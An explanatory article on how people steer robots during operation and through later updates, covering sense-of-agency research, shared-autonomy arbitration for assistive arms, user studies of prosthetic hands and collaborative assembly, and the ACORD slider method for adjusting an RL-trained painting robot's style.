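# How people steer robots, during operation and through later updates

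## What it means to have control over a robot's behaviour

A robot is a machine, controlled by a computer program, that senses its surroundings and physically acts on them. People determine what it does by writing the program, choosing its settings, giving it tasks, driving it with a joystick, pushing its arm aside or switching it off. Researchers in human-robot interaction study how much these inputs change a robot's behaviour, and what people experience when giving them.

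*Towards Trustworthy Physical Intelligence* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) divides the history of robots into three generations. Robots of the 1950s to the 1970s repeated fixed motions without sensor feedback, so whoever wrote the sequence of motions controlled the robot completely. From the 1970s to the 2000s, robots reacted to cameras and force sensors by following if-then rules. Since the 2010s, robots have planned their own movements and learned from experience. A learned program usually contains no line about how to hold a cup, so a person who dislikes the way a robot holds cups needs another way to change its grip.

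### A robot washes a mug

A robot's *policy* is the rule, often a neural network, that maps what the robot observes to what it does. For a household robot doing the washing-up, the policy takes in camera images and joint positions and outputs the arm's next movement.

A *reward function* scores outcomes or behaviour numerically, and the robot's software searches for the behaviour that scores highest. Suppose the manufacturer's reward function gives 10 points for each clean item and subtracts 1 point per minute. Washing the mug while holding it by the handle takes one minute and scores 9, while cradling it by the body takes two minutes and scores 8. Because the score doesn't account for the glue, the best policy always holds the mug by the handle, even though nothing has malfunctioned. If the owner could add a 5-point penalty for holding this mug by the handle, that grip would score only 4,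 and the best policy would cradle the mug instead. The arm would still hold it by the handle until the software had worked out a new policy or plan.

Some engineers write the score as a cost to minimise, which is a reward with the sign reversed. *The Sense of Agency in Assistive Robotics Using Shared Autonomy* (Collier, Narayan and Admoni, 2025) uses a cost based on the distance between a robot's gripper and its goal. Other robots have no explicit reward function because their makers train the policy to imitate recorded human demonstrations.

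*Robot autonomy* most commonly means the degree to which a robot works without a person's involvement. The washing-up robot is highly autonomous in this sense because it can work while its owner is at the office.

### During a run and between runs

The owner could intervene at several moments. These interventions differ in when the owner gives the input, which run (one performance of the task from start to finish) it changes, and how long the change lasts.

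| What the owner does | When | Which run changes | How long the change lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holds the arm back from the mug | During a wash | The current one | Until the owner lets go |
| Says "more gently" | During a wash | The current one | Until the wash ends |
| Tells the robot to skip the mug today | Before a wash | The next one | One run |
| Marks the mug as fragile in the settings | Between washes | All later ones | Until someone changes the setting |

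The top two rows are *synchronous steering*, in which human input during a run changes that run. The bottom two are *asynchronous steering*, in which input that a person gives before or between runs, or that a system processes afterwards, changes later runs. When a person gives input does not determine how long its effect lasts. An instruction from before a run can expire the same day, and a robot could store "more gently", said during a run, and apply it permanently.

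A single correction can also be both synchronous and asynchronous. Suppose the owner sees the gripper closing on the mug's handle, takes over the arm and moves the grip to the body of the mug. The synchronous effect is that the mug is saved. The robot also records the episode, and the manufacturer retrains the policy on it overnight. The asynchronous effect is that from the next day the robot grips the mug by its body unprompted. Saving the mug required somebody in the kitchen who was paying attention and reacted quickly enough. The retraining could happen with nobody there, but it depended on the manufacturer, who decides whether the recording enters the training data and what else goes in with it.

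### Having control and feeling in control

*Human agency* over a robot is a person's actual ability to decide, change or stop what the robot does. The *sense of agency* is the feeling of controlling one's actions and their results. A person can have either without the other. For example, an owner who sets a slider to "gentle" may feel in control when the robot moves gently, even if the slider isn't connected to the motors. Conversely, an owner whose correction was used to train the robot overnight did change its behaviour, but may never connect the robot's new grip with that correction.

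The best-known psychological account of the feeling of control is the comparator model, which grew out of research on how the brain controls movement. *Goals rather than predictions determine the sense of agency* illustrates the classical version with a light switch. When a person wants the light on, their motor system computes a command for the hand, which presses the switch and turns on the light. Meanwhile, a copy of the command goes to a forward model, a process that predicts what the person is about to perceive. When prediction and perception match, the person experiences the light as their own doing. A noticeable mismatch weakens that experience. The prediction also helps control movement, because, as *What Is the Sense of Agency and Why Does it Matter?* explains, a system that relied only on feedback would respond slowly to its errors.

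Experiments have supported some of the model's predictions. *Working Memory as a Candidate Mechanism*, a review, reports that delaying or distorting the feedback from people's actions consistently lowers their sense of agency. A robot could have the same effect when someone pushes a joystick to the left, the robot's own software adds a forward movement towards the mug, and the arm goes somewhere in between. The model leaves open which comparison matters. *Goals rather than predictions determine the sense of agency* argues that the sense of agency depends on whether the outcome fits the person's goal, not on whether it fits the prediction. If that is right, an arm that reaches the mug by an unexpected path might reduce its user's sense of agency very little, whereas on the classical model the unexpected path would itself reduce it.

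The feeling of agency has proved awkward to measure. *Judgement and the Feeling of Agency When Instructing a Computer to Act* (2026) separates this feeling, which comes before reflection, from the judgement of agency, which people form on reflection. Researchers measure the judgement by asking people about it. Tapal, Oren and colleagues (2017), in *The Sense of Agency Scale*, developed a questionnaire on samples of 236 and 408 people and found two correlated factors in the answers, a positive sense of agency and a negative one. Their scale covers a person's general beliefs about being in control of mind, body and immediate surroundings, but not control over a particular event or a robot.

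Robot researchers have therefore adapted the original scale. Yang, Patel and colleagues (2025), in *Preserving Sense of Agency*, wrote six items about a particular household robot, covering control, intention, predictability of outcomes, free will, decision making and responsibility, and averaged the answers on a five-point scale. Answers to the six items were consistent with one another (Cronbach's alpha, a measure of internal consistency that normally runs from 0 to 1, was 0.847). This is some evidence that the items measure one thing, but the validation of the original scale does not automatically carry over to new questions about a machine.

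Researchers usually measure the unreflective feeling of agency through intentional binding, an effect that Haggard and colleagues first reported. A participant presses a key and hears a tone a moment later. People perceive the press as later and the tone as earlier than when either occurs alone, so the interval between them seems shorter. Experimenters measure this in two ways. With a Libet clock, participants report where a rotating hand stood at the press or at the tone, which shows how far the perceived time of each shifted. With interval estimation, they judge only the length of the gap, so the two shifts can't be separated. The shrinkage is supposed to indicate agency, and early evidence seemed to support this. According to *Evaluating the Bayesian causal inference model of intentional binding through computational modeling*, the interval seemed to stretch when a magnetic pulse to the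 brain caused the movement, and the compression disappeared when participants believed that the press had not caused the tone.

That last result also suggests that binding may track causation and have little to do with intention. *Arousal, interindividual differences and temporal binding* states that binding appears whenever cause and effect are linked, even when experimenters control for agency and intention. *On the Role of Interoception in Body and Object Perception* cites studies that found comparable binding without any intended action, and adds that where intention did make a difference, it was rather small. *Measuring general sense of agency* cites experiments in which binding was unrelated to participants' direct ratings of their control.

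Binding has a serious weakness as a measure for robots, because a person whose joystick merely triggers a movement chosen by the software has still caused that movement and might show binding. Questionnaires are more direct, but they capture only a considered opinion. Neither method measures human agency, which has to be tested by varying the person's input and seeing whether the robot's behaviour changes with it.

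### Robot autonomy and human control are not opposites

Kim, Anthis and Sebo (2024), in *A Taxonomy of Robot Autonomy for Human-Robot Interaction*, found that much of their field treats control as a fixed quantity, so that whatever the robot gains, the person loses. They reviewed 500 papers that mention autonomy. Of these, 238 used the word only as a label, and 235 stated or implied a definition. In 178 of the 235, autonomy meant the absence of a human operator. Several standard scales also assume that 90 per cent human involvement leaves 10 per cent for the robot.

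Kim and colleagues replace the single scale with six forms of autonomy. *Operational* autonomy, the older notion, is the degree to which the operator is uninvolved while the robot runs. *Intentional* autonomy is the degree to which the robot's own behaviour is directed at a goal that it represents internally. The two vary independently. A remotely driven robot and a drone swarm are both low in operational autonomy because their operators are heavily involved, but the swarm does a great deal of goal-directed work of its own, while the driven robot would sit idle without its operator. A robot that wanders at random is high in operational autonomy but low in intentional autonomy, because it has neither an operator nor a goal. *Shared* autonomy covers cases where the person and the robot are both intentionally involved, whether they act at the same time or take turns.

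A fourth form, *non-deterministic* autonomy, is the degree to which people leave the robot's behaviour unspecified before a run. "Forward one metre, turn left" leaves the robot almost no latitude, while "go to the kitchen" leaves it a lot. Kim and colleagues admit that nobody really knows how to measure this. The remaining two forms are *cognitive* autonomy, which includes reasoning and choosing, and *physical* autonomy, which includes freedom to move about or to run without recharging.

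The most important distinction for the mug is between runtime and the time before it. Once the owner has marked the mug as fragile, the robot may wash it at full operational autonomy, with no one at home, and still handle it as the owner decided. We can therefore infer little about the owner's control over the run from their absence during it. But a robot that follows the manufacturer's rules in the same empty kitchen is at the same point on the operational axis. The taxonomy needs a supplement here because its axes do not distinguish one human from another. Yang and colleagues make that distinction in their household questionnaire by asking whether the user or a third party specified what the robot does.

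Because a robot's autonomy and its user's control are separate axes, a robot can do more without its user controlling less, but some designs make this impossible. In the arm that Collier and colleagues built, the direction of movement depends on a weighted mix of the user's command and the robot's, so giving more weight to one means giving less to the other.

### Practical reasons for keeping people in control

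There are everyday reasons for human control, in addition to theorists' formal arguments and the duties European law imposes. Frijns (2024) gives three in *Designing for interactions that enable end user impacts on robot behavior*. First, designers cannot foresee every use of a robot, so somebody has to be able to adapt its behaviour to the situation. Second, users have tacit knowledge, which comes from bodily experience and is hard to put into words. For example, a care worker may know how to approach a particular resident without being able to write it down as a specification. Third, being able to adapt a robot supports people's agency and self-efficacy, meaning that they can act on their own aims and see themselves as capable of it.

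Unforeseen use seems the hardest of these to dispute. No manufacturer could have put a fact like the glued handle in a reward function. Still, some users may not adjust a robot well, and Frijns adds the condition that the robot's design should make clear what it can do, what information it is processing and how it makes decisions. People easily misjudge what a robot can do, because a humanoid body leads them to expect humanlike abilities that it may lack.

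A stronger claim than the one about agency is that control is good for people's health. Yang and colleagues draw on it to warn that a household robot which reduces its user's sense of control could make that user worse off over time. The classic evidence is an experiment that the psychologists Ellen Langer and Judith Rodin ran in a Connecticut nursing home and reported in *The effects of choice and enhanced personal responsibility for the aged* (1976). They suspected that residents were debilitated partly because they had almost nothing left to decide.

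Langer and Rodin picked two floors with similar residents and assigned one treatment to each at random. At a meeting on the fourth floor, the home's administrator stressed the residents' responsibility for themselves. These residents got choices to make, such as how to arrange their furniture, and a plant to look after. At a meeting on the second floor, the administrator stressed the staff's responsibility, and the staff watered the plants. According to *Study Langer & Rodin (1976)* in the World Database of Happiness, happiness scores on the fourth floor rose from 6.31 one week before the talks to 6.65 three weeks after, while those on the second floor fell from 5.99 to 5.84. The difference in change was significant at the 5 per cent level. Langer and Rodin also reported gains in alertness and active participation.

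Eighteen months later the researchers returned and interpreted the nurses' ratings and the health and mortality figures as signs of a lasting benefit. This follow-up made the study famous. James Coyne, a clinical psychologist and severe critic of Langer, recalls it as claiming that mortality had halved. A published correction then reduced the test statistic for mortality from z = 3.14 to z = 1.73. On a two-sided test, that raises the probability of so large a difference arising by chance from about 0.002 to about 0.08, and the correction called the result "only marginally significant". Few people noticed the correction, which had six scholarly citations to the study's 848, according to a count by Coyne reported in McKnight's, in *Did a crackpot give a keynote speech at last month's LeadingAge conference?*

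In *Hotels and houseplants*, Mike Hall concludes that there was no true effect on mortality. That goes too far, since a result that misses the usual threshold does not prove there was no effect. His objection to the randomisation is stronger, and it also applies to the happiness scores. The study randomised two floors rather than 91 individual residents, so a sunnier corridor or kinder staff on the fourth floor could have produced the same pattern. The happiness scores also come from only 45 people, with 51 per cent not responding. The treatment combined a pep talk, choices and a plant, so it is impossible to isolate the effect of the choices.

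The larger studies are observational. *Association between sense of control and all-cause mortality* followed a national sample for 12 years and found lower mortality among people with a higher sense of control, in a graded pattern that remained after adjustment for age and other factors. Its discussion calls the link between changes in control and changes in risk causal. Illness is an obvious alternative explanation, because people who are getting sicker lose control over their lives and also die sooner. Adjustment can remove this effect only to the extent that the researchers measured illness.

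## Sharing control of an assistive arm

Some people who cannot use their own arms control a robot arm mounted on their wheelchair. Controlling it with a joystick is hard. *Point and Go* (Wang, Jiang et al., 2025) explains that these users often have input devices with only two or three axes, while the arm can have seven joints. The usual workaround is mode switching, in which the joystick moves the gripper in one mode and tilts it in another, and the user presses a button to change modes. Over three kitchen tasks with this scheme, people changed mode about 11 times per attempt and interrupted their joystick input about 53 times.

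Shared autonomy relieves the user of part of this work. The software computes its own movement towards the mug and combines it with the user's. Engineers call the rule that decides how much weight each command gets *arbitration*. The arm that Collier and colleagues built uses a common version:

output = α × robot command + (1 − α) × user command

Each command is a velocity. At α = 0 the arm follows the joystick's command, and at α = 1 it follows the software's.

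Suppose the mug is straight ahead and the user pushes left, perhaps to get round a glass that the software hasn't detected. If the forward and left commands are equally strong, the arm moves about 18 degrees away from the user's direction at α = 0.25, 45 degrees at α = 0.5, and about 72 degrees at α = 0.75, where the blend is three parts forward to one part left. Raising α from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.25 therefore turns the arm by unequal amounts, about 18 degrees for the first and last steps and 27 degrees for each of the two in between.

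In this arm, the formula sets only the direction. The joystick sets the speed, except very close to the goal, where the software slows the gripper down. The arm stops when users let go of the joystick, so even at α = 1, when they cannot steer at all, they still decide whether it moves.

### What 24 people felt and what they chose

Collier and colleagues recruited 24 people from a university participant pool, most of them under 31, to grasp objects with a seven-joint arm and a three-axis joystick. In the first part of the study, the experimenters set α without telling participants its value. Participants made five pairs of attempts to grasp a small can, and after each pair they judged which attempt had more assistance. Most could detect a difference of 0.2 in α, but not one of 0.1. They also rated the second attempt of each pair on four statements, including one about whether they felt they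 controlled the arm's movement.

Ratings on all four statements fell as α rose. The drop came at middle values of α, with no reliable difference between 0 and 0.25 or between 0.75 and 1. Blending also changes the arm's direction fastest at middle values, which may partly explain this pattern.

Participants who reported a greater sense of agency also tended to have moved the gripper along a longer path (r = 0.52 over 120 attempts). Collier and colleagues read this as a possible trade-off between the sense of agency and performance, but the correlation is weaker evidence for that than it looks, because α affected both measures. The software always pointed straight at the correct object, so raising α was bound to shorten the path, and it also lowered the sense of agency. The two measures would therefore move together even if neither influenced the other. Some attempts at high α combined a nearly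 ideal path with an agency score above the neutral point, which suggests that the conflict is not strict. The more striking result is that people felt less in control even though the software never targeted the wrong object.

In the second part, participants could adjust α at any moment with a dial. Each made eight attempts to grasp a thin bottle or a golf ball on a tee, and the experimenters told them that speed didn't matter. The average α was at or near 0.5 in 53.6 per cent of the 192 attempts, near 1 in about 20 per cent, and at 0 in under 5 per cent.

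The dial settings are weak evidence that people like to share control equally with a robot, because the dial started at 0.5 and stayed at the same setting throughout two thirds of the attempts. Only 15.6 per cent of attempts included a change large enough for people to perceive. Collier and colleagues acknowledge that the default may have biased the choices, and they suspect that operating a dial while driving an arm was too demanding for many participants. Some may also have been content with 0.5, and the data can't separate these explanations.

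The agency ratings also come only from attempts in which the experimenters had fixed α, so they may not apply to the half of the study in which participants set it themselves. Someone who turns the dial to 1 has chosen to delegate the steering, and might feel quite differently from someone who finds that the joystick has stopped steering for no apparent reason.

### Measuring disagreement while the arm moves

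A robot that is supposed to preserve its user's sense of agency can't stop every few seconds to hand out a questionnaire. Collier and colleagues propose a substitute, the *disagreement angle*, which is the angle between the movement the user commands and the movement the arm executes. In the example with the mug it was 45 degrees at α = 0.5 and 72 at α = 0.75. The software knows both arrows at every instant, so it can compute the angle continuously:

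disagreement angle = atan2(|output × user command|, output · user command)

Here × is the cross product of the two arrows, · is their dot product, and atan2 converts these two numbers into an angle. A future arm could lower α whenever the angle stays large.

The idea follows the comparator model, with the user's command as the expected result and the executed movement as the actual one. In the study, larger average angles were associated with lower agency scores. Collier and colleagues suggest that the angle reflects the unreflective feeling of agency, but these scores came from a questionnaire, which captures the considered judgement. They did not test the angle against a measure of the feeling, such as intentional binding.

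A small angle can also mean either that the arm is following the user or that the user has given up and is pushing the joystick whichever way the arm is already moving. A study of arms that set α themselves had found something like the second case more than a decade earlier.

### Setting α from a guess about the goal

Most shared-autonomy systems have no dial. *Formalizing Assistive Teleoperation* (Dragan and Srinivasa, 2012) describes an approach in which the software predicts what the user is reaching for and sets α according to its confidence in the prediction. When confidence is zero, the user has full control. One simple measure of confidence is 1 − d/D, where d is the distance to the predicted object and D is a cut-off beyond which confidence is zero. With a cut-off of 40 centimetres, confidence is 0.25 at a distance of 30 centimetres and 0.75 at 10.

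The crudest way to guess which object the user wants is to pick the nearest one. A better method also uses the path taken so far. Suppose a mug was 40 centimetres from the starting point and a bowl 50. The user has moved the gripper 20 centimetres, and now the mug is 28 centimetres away and the bowl 31. The mug is nearer, but reaching it by this route means a detour of 8 centimetres (20 + 28 − 40), compared with 1 centimetre for the bowl (20 + 31 − 50). The method assigns each goal a probability that falls exponentially with the detour it implies, so it picks the bowl. Dragan and Srinivasa found that, on recorded movements from their experiment, this method identified the right object for much more of the time than the nearest-object rule did.

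In the experiment, eight students steered an arm by moving their own bodies in front of a camera. A timid version of the assistance raised α as the robot's confidence grew but never took over completely. An aggressive version took full control once confidence passed a threshold. The timid version was faster when the robot predicted the wrong object, while the aggressive one was faster for every participant when the robot was right and the task was hard. Dragan and Srinivasa calculated that aggressive help saves time overall only if the robot is wrong in fewer than 16 per cent of cases.

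When the task was easy and the robot guessed correctly, participants' opinions were split. Some preferred timid help, even though it was slightly slower, because they felt more in control. Others followed the aggressive robot's motion and found that it matched their intentions very well. They still felt in control and did not realise that they had almost no control over the robot. The disagreement angle would have been small, so an arm that relied on it would not have detected a problem to correct.

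Blending can also stop the arm when the user wants it to move. If the user pushes left and the software pushes right with equal force, the commands cancel at α = 0.5. Dragan and Srinivasa proved that some other push will always free the arm, except in two perverse designs. In one, the software responds to every possible push with a command in exactly the opposite direction, and α always takes the value that makes the two cancel, which is 1/(k + 1) if the robot's command is k times as strong as the user's. In the other, the software always takes full control and commands no movement. The proof guarantees only that the user can move the arm, not that they can move it where they want.

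Javdani, Admoni and colleagues (2017), in *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization for Teleoperation and Teaming*, raise two more serious objections. First, averaging two sensible commands can produce a bad one. If the user steers left around a vase and the software steers right, the average goes into the vase. Second, the software often becomes confident too late. When people used an arm to spear bites of food from a plate, a system that waited until it was confident helped for only 31 per cent of the time and took an average of 29.4 seconds to start helping.

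Their alternative does without α. The software keeps a probability for every possible goal, and for each movement the arm could make next it works out the expected remaining cost:

expected cost = sum over all goals of (probability of the goal × remaining cost of reaching it)

The software then combines the user's own movement with the one that has the lowest expected cost. If there are four bites on the plate, turning the fork downwards and approaching the plate is useful for all of them, so the arm can begin before the software has identified which one the user wants. The probabilities depend only on what the user does with the joystick. If the arm's own movements counted as evidence, drifting towards a bite would steadily raise the estimated probability that the user wanted it.

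Javdani and colleagues found that participants reached their goals faster and with less joystick input with the new method than with confidence-based blending. Participants preferred the new method for the food task but had no clear preference for simple grasping. Unlike the later arm with the dial, this arm keeps moving towards the position with the lowest expected cost when the user lets go of the joystick.

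### When less effort does not bring more satisfaction

Most of these participants could have picked up the objects by hand. In *On the Relationship between Autonomy, Performance, and Satisfaction*, Kim, Hazlett and colleagues (a different group from the one that wrote the taxonomy of autonomy) described a three-week study of people with spinal cord injuries, for whom such arms are intended. Ten people practised fetching household objects from two shelves for one to two hours a week. Some drove the gripper manually in every direction. The others clicked on an object in a camera image, and the arm moved to it and grasped it.

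The journal version, *How Autonomy Impacts Performance and Satisfaction* (Kim, Knudsen and colleagues, 2012), reports that the autonomous mode required significantly less effort. Completion times were comparable by the end because manual users had become much quicker with practice. Autonomous users were not more satisfied, however. On a scale from −3 to +3 for a device's effect on a person's life, manual users averaged 2.19 and autonomous users 2.00. In interviews, participants saw the benefits of the robot's autonomy but found it satisfying to be in charge when they drove it themselves.

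This result supports the conclusion that saving people effort did not make them noticeably happier with the arm. It does not establish that disabled users prefer manual control, though researchers have cited it as showing that. Each participant was randomly assigned to one mode, so nobody compared the two. The gap of 0.19 is small relative to the standard deviation of 0.67 in the autonomous group, and that group scored higher on the self-esteem part of the scale.

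Gopinath, Jain and Argall (2016), in *Human-in-the-Loop Optimization of Shared Autonomy in Assistive Robotics*, let users set the arbitration themselves. Their 17 participants, four of whom had spinal cord injuries, first tried several levels of assistance. They then asked for "more" or "a little less" until they were satisfied, which took about ten minutes. An operator responded to each request by adjusting three numbers: the confidence at which help starts, the confidence at which it reaches its maximum, and the maximum itself. The operator made these adjustments between attempts, so the steering was asynchronous, unlike turning a dial in mid-grasp, which is synchronous.

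In 7 of the 34 rounds of customisation, participants settled on a setting that was clearly slower than the maximum assistance they had already tried, and in 14 they settled on one that needed more mode switches. So some people gave up performance to keep more control, though in most rounds the chosen setting was not clearly slower. When participants adjusted the arm again for a second task, those with injuries asked for more assistance on average and the others asked for less. With four injured participants this is only a hint, but it suggests that results from students, on whom many assistive arms are tested, may not hold for disabled users. Collier and colleagues warn against applying their results directly to disabled users.

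### Cases where help and control go together

Collier and colleagues cite four studies in which more automation improved the sense of agency. In one, by Inoue, Takeda and Kimura (2017), people credited themselves with improvements that came from the assistance, even when they knew about it. This makes sense if the sense of agency depends on whether the outcome fits the person's goal, because help that produces the intended result can feel like skill. Movement that veers 72 degrees from the joystick's direction is harder to mistake for one's own doing. The four studies involved other tasks and kinds of automation, so they don't contradict the result with the seven-joint arm, but they do show that assistance doesn't always reduce the sense of agency.

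Performance can also improve without autonomy. Wang and colleagues kept the user in charge of the arm and changed what the joystick does. Pushing it sideways turns the gripper, and pushing it forward moves the gripper in the direction it points. Their 11 non-disabled participants finished 31 per cent faster than with ordinary mode switching and felt more in control.

People sometimes choose less control than they could have. *Voluntary Triggering of Shared-Autonomous Prosthetic Control via IMU-Based Motion Gestures* (Zaman, Shi and Jiang, 2025) tested a prosthetic hand on 11 able-bodied people and one man born with a limb difference on both sides. In autonomous mode, the hand grasped and let go automatically, based on input from a wrist camera and touch sensors. In hybrid mode, it grasped automatically, but the wearer triggered the release by flapping an elbow. In manual mode, the wearer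 triggered both the grasp and the release.

| Mode | Successful actions | Feeling of control (1–5) | Average rating (1–5) | Votes for daily use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomous | 85.9% | 2.25 | 2.80 | 4.5 |
| Hybrid | 93.3% | 3.25 | 3.63 | 4.5 |
| Manual | 95.3% | 4.17 | 3.75 | 3 |

Manual control was the most accurate mode but got the fewest votes. Zaman and colleagues attribute the low vote to the continual effort of making gestures, and say the novelty of a hand that acts by itself may also have swayed some people. Manual control was not clearly the least liked, since it got the best average rating and the margin was only one and a half votes among twelve people (undecided participants split theirs), which could easily have gone the other way. The participant with the limb difference was most comfortable with manual mode because it was predictable, but would have preferred the autonomous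 mode for everyday use if it were more reliable. He also tried a fourth mode, in which the hand acts autonomously and a gesture immediately reverses what it is doing, and liked that best.

### Letting people pick their own part of a task

In all the blended arms, the person and the robot compete for control of a single movement. When a job can be split into parts, they can divide the parts between them. *Dynamic Human-Robot Role Allocation through Entropy-Based Monitoring and LLM Reasoning* (Merlo, Lagomarsino and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 14 students and staff at an Italian research institute, who worked with a robot arm to assemble two puzzle figures from 14 pieces.

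In one condition, a screen assigned pieces to both partners. In the other, people placed whatever pieces they liked, and the robot chose from the rest. It scored each remaining piece by multiplying several factors and took the one with the lowest positive score. A piece that could not yet go in, or that would get in the way of what the person was doing, had a factor of zero, which ruled it out. People could also state wishes aloud, such as "Do the upper part of the tree". A language model gave a factor of 0.01 to the pieces they wanted the robot to place and 100 to the pieces they wanted to place themselves. Other things being equal, the robot took the piece furthest from the person's hand.

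Twelve of the 14 participants preferred to choose. They reported less frustration and no significant increase in mental demand, found the robot more predictable, and spent less time waiting. One participant had no preference. Another preferred the assigned parts, saying that the robot seemed to follow a strategy and that they trusted it, though they hadn't understood the strategy.

The free condition was also faster, but part of that gain may have come from people doing more of the work. People who could choose placed 8.7 pieces on average, against exactly 7 when the system assigned them, and in the assigned condition the robot's fixed pace determined when the job ended. Only the people who chose their own pieces could give the robot spoken instructions, so the comparison can't show how much of the benefit came from that choice and how much from directing the robot. An instruction given while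 the robot was moving a piece affected only its next choice, and the robot continued the current movement as planned.

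## Adjusting the style of a robot that paints on its own

People in the puzzle study could influence which piece the robot took next, but not how it moved the piece. With ACORD (Adjustable Control Of RL Dynamics), the task stays the same and the user changes how the robot does it during the run. "RL" stands for reinforcement learning, in which a robot learns its policy by trial and error, guided by a reward function. The user of such a robot normally has little say in its style, because the robot comes with whichever policy scored best in training.

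Sheidlower, Murdock and colleagues (2024), in *Online Behavior Modification for Expressive User Control of RL-Trained Robots*, presented ACORD as a first example of what they call *online behavior modification*. They set three conditions for it:

- The robot must always make progress on its task by itself, and must not fail at it.
- At least one feature of its behaviour, such as speed, must have a setting that the user can change.
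- The user must be able to understand what the setting does, and must have an interface for changing it freely during the run.

One example is a dishwashing robot whose owner wants it to move more slowly when it cleans a favourite mug. Moving a slider is synchronous steering, but it needs no α, because the slider's value is an input to the policy rather than a command that competes with the policy's own. The robot has already learned to wash mugs both slowly and quickly.

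### How a slider gets its meaning

Each slider has a value k between 0 and 1. For a speed slider, training has to find the speeds that 0 and 1 stand for, because nobody knows in advance how slow or fast the robot can go and still do the job. The designers therefore can't set them beforehand to, say, 5 and 50 centimetres per second.

The policy receives k as part of the state, alongside the robot's positions and velocities. A second neural network, the discriminator W, sees only the feature that the slider is supposed to control, and guesses k from it. For a speed slider, W looks at how fast the robot is moving and guesses where the slider stands. At each step the robot then earns one of three rewards:

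- a large penalty if it has failed, for example by crashing
- a smaller fixed penalty if it is not making progress
- −log|W − k| in all other cases, averaged over the sliders if there are several

Suppose the slider is at k = 0.8. If the discriminator estimates 0.7 from the robot's speed, the gap is 0.1 and the reward is about 2.3. If it estimates 0.3, the gap is 0.5 and the reward is only about 0.7. The robot therefore earns the most reward by moving at a speed that reveals the slider's position. It can't reveal the position in another way, such as by leaning to one side, because W receives only the speed as input.

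The discriminator learns at the same time, from stored examples of the robot's behaviour under different values of k. Its training minimises the average squared error of its guesses plus a second term, 1/(range of guesses + a tiny number). A discriminator that always guessed 0.5 would have an average squared error of only about 0.08, but its guesses would have no range, so the second term would be very large. The second term therefore pushes the guesses apart, and Sheidlower and colleagues found that training settled faster with it.

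During training, the program also draws new random values of k from time to time. If it changes them too often, the robot never learns to hold a setting, and if too rarely, the robot doesn't learn to react when somebody moves a slider. An interval of about half a run worked well.

Sheidlower and colleagues first tried ACORD on a simulated two-legged walker, with one slider for its speed and one for the tilt of its body. The speed slider still changed the walker's speed widely at different tilts. Across many settings, the walker avoided crashing about 94 per cent of the time, which doesn't meet the first condition, that the robot never fail. The reward function penalizes failure heavily but can't rule it out, and Sheidlower and colleagues accept that safety-critical uses might need additional methods.

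### Hearts and houses

In the test with people, a robot arm held a brush and traced a house and then a heart, following a red outline on paper. The researchers recruited 24 people from their university and the surrounding area. They excluded one who ignored the robot and gave uniform answers, and analysed the data of the other 23. Everyone painted under three conditions, in varying order, and the robot did the tracing in all three.

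With ACORD, participants used two on-screen sliders, one for the brush's height, which changes the width of the stroke, and one for the brush's angle. In the fixed-style condition, they picked one of six styles from example images before the robot started and couldn't change anything afterwards. In the shared-autonomy condition, they moved the brush up, down and around with a hand controller, while software predicted which of the six styles they wanted and pulled the brush towards it, with α set to 0.5.

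| | ACORD | Six fixed styles | Shared autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed that they had control | 82% | 30% | 73% |
| Mental demand | Higher | Lowest | Higher |
| Coverage of the outline | Better | Worst | Better |
| Consistency of the tracing | Second | Best | Third |

Eighty-three per cent of participants preferred ACORD to the fixed styles. Sheidlower and colleagues had also expected people to prefer ACORD to shared autonomy and to feel slightly less in control when using ACORD, but the data support neither expectation, and the gap between 82 and 73 per cent is two people.

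Participants preferred ACORD to the fixed styles even though it took more work. They rated picking a style and watching as much less demanding than either of the other conditions. People may not accept the extra effort in something they use all day, like the prosthetic hand. Several participants also remarked that the fixed styles would be ideal for mass production.

The sliders let participants change the style during the run and also gave them a continuous range instead of six fixed options. Either could have made people feel more in control, so we can't tell how much of the difference between 82 and 30 per cent is due to steering in real time. A condition in which people set the sliders beforehand and then left them alone would have separated the two effects.

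The fixed styles did worst on one accuracy measure, coverage, and best on the other, consistency. Coverage depended on how much of the red outline was still visible when the robot had finished. The fixed styles probably did worst on it because the bristles dragged behind the brush and shifted the whole painting a little to one side. Consistency was the same measure after a computer had moved and rotated each painting to fit the outline as well as possible, which removed the shift. ACORD did better than shared autonomy overall because of its results on the heart, but worse on the house.

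Sheidlower and colleagues take the coverage result as a sign that people used their control to compensate for the robot's error. This is plausible, but a participant who just liked thick strokes would also have covered more of the line. The consistency measure has the opposite problem, because it counts a deliberate flourish as a mistake. Neither measure can separate bad tracing from style, which is the subject of the study.

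Some people in the shared-autonomy condition painted polka dots, although none of the six styles contained dots and the instructions were to trace the line. They raised the brush as far as it would go and let go of the joystick, and the assistance brought the brush back down to the paper. They had worked out what the assistance would do and used it to make the dots. Tufts University's *Advancing values-driven AI and human-robot interaction* describes another case, in which researchers made an assistive arm "help" people towards the wrong goal. Most users noticed and found ways to achieve what they wanted anyway.

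### What the sliders leave out

ACORD lets users adjust only the features that its designers picked before training. Sliders for speed and force would do little to help the owner of the mug with the glued handle, who needs to change where the robot grips it. Sheidlower and colleagues suggest working with users to find out which features they want to adjust. They doubt that a large number of sliders would remain usable. They cite related methods that can learn up to 25 separate settings, but tested only two themselves.

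Sliders can also conflict. If one is set to move the robot forwards and another to move it backwards, no behaviour satisfies both, and the user may get a result that seems to match neither setting. Even sensible features can interfere with each other, for instance if an arm can only scrub hard at low speed.

No slider setting stops the robot, because training penalises it whenever it makes no progress. The user can make it wash the mug slowly, but needs a separate switch to keep it from washing the mug at all.

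Much of this is hard to see in a painting task, where mistakes do little harm. An odd combination of settings produces an unusual painted heart, which the participant may even like, whereas odd settings on a dishwashing robot could break something. Participants also used the sliders for only one session of about 45 minutes and didn't have to live with the results.

### Driving one joint while the robot does the rest

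The polka dots are an example of a use the robot's designers never planned. To help people with such uses, Sheidlower's group used *partitioned control*, in which the user directly controls some of the robot's movements and a learned policy controls the others. Each movement has a single controller, so this arrangement doesn't need α either.

In one example, a woman has a robot arm that carries cups of tea. To water her flowers, she sends it across the flower bed with a cup of water and turns its wrist on the way to tip the cup. The robot learned to carry cups by being penalised for spills, so a well-trained policy almost never encounters a tipped cup, and its behaviour when it does can be erratic. Engineers call such a state *out of distribution*, meaning outside the range of situations the policy usually encounters.

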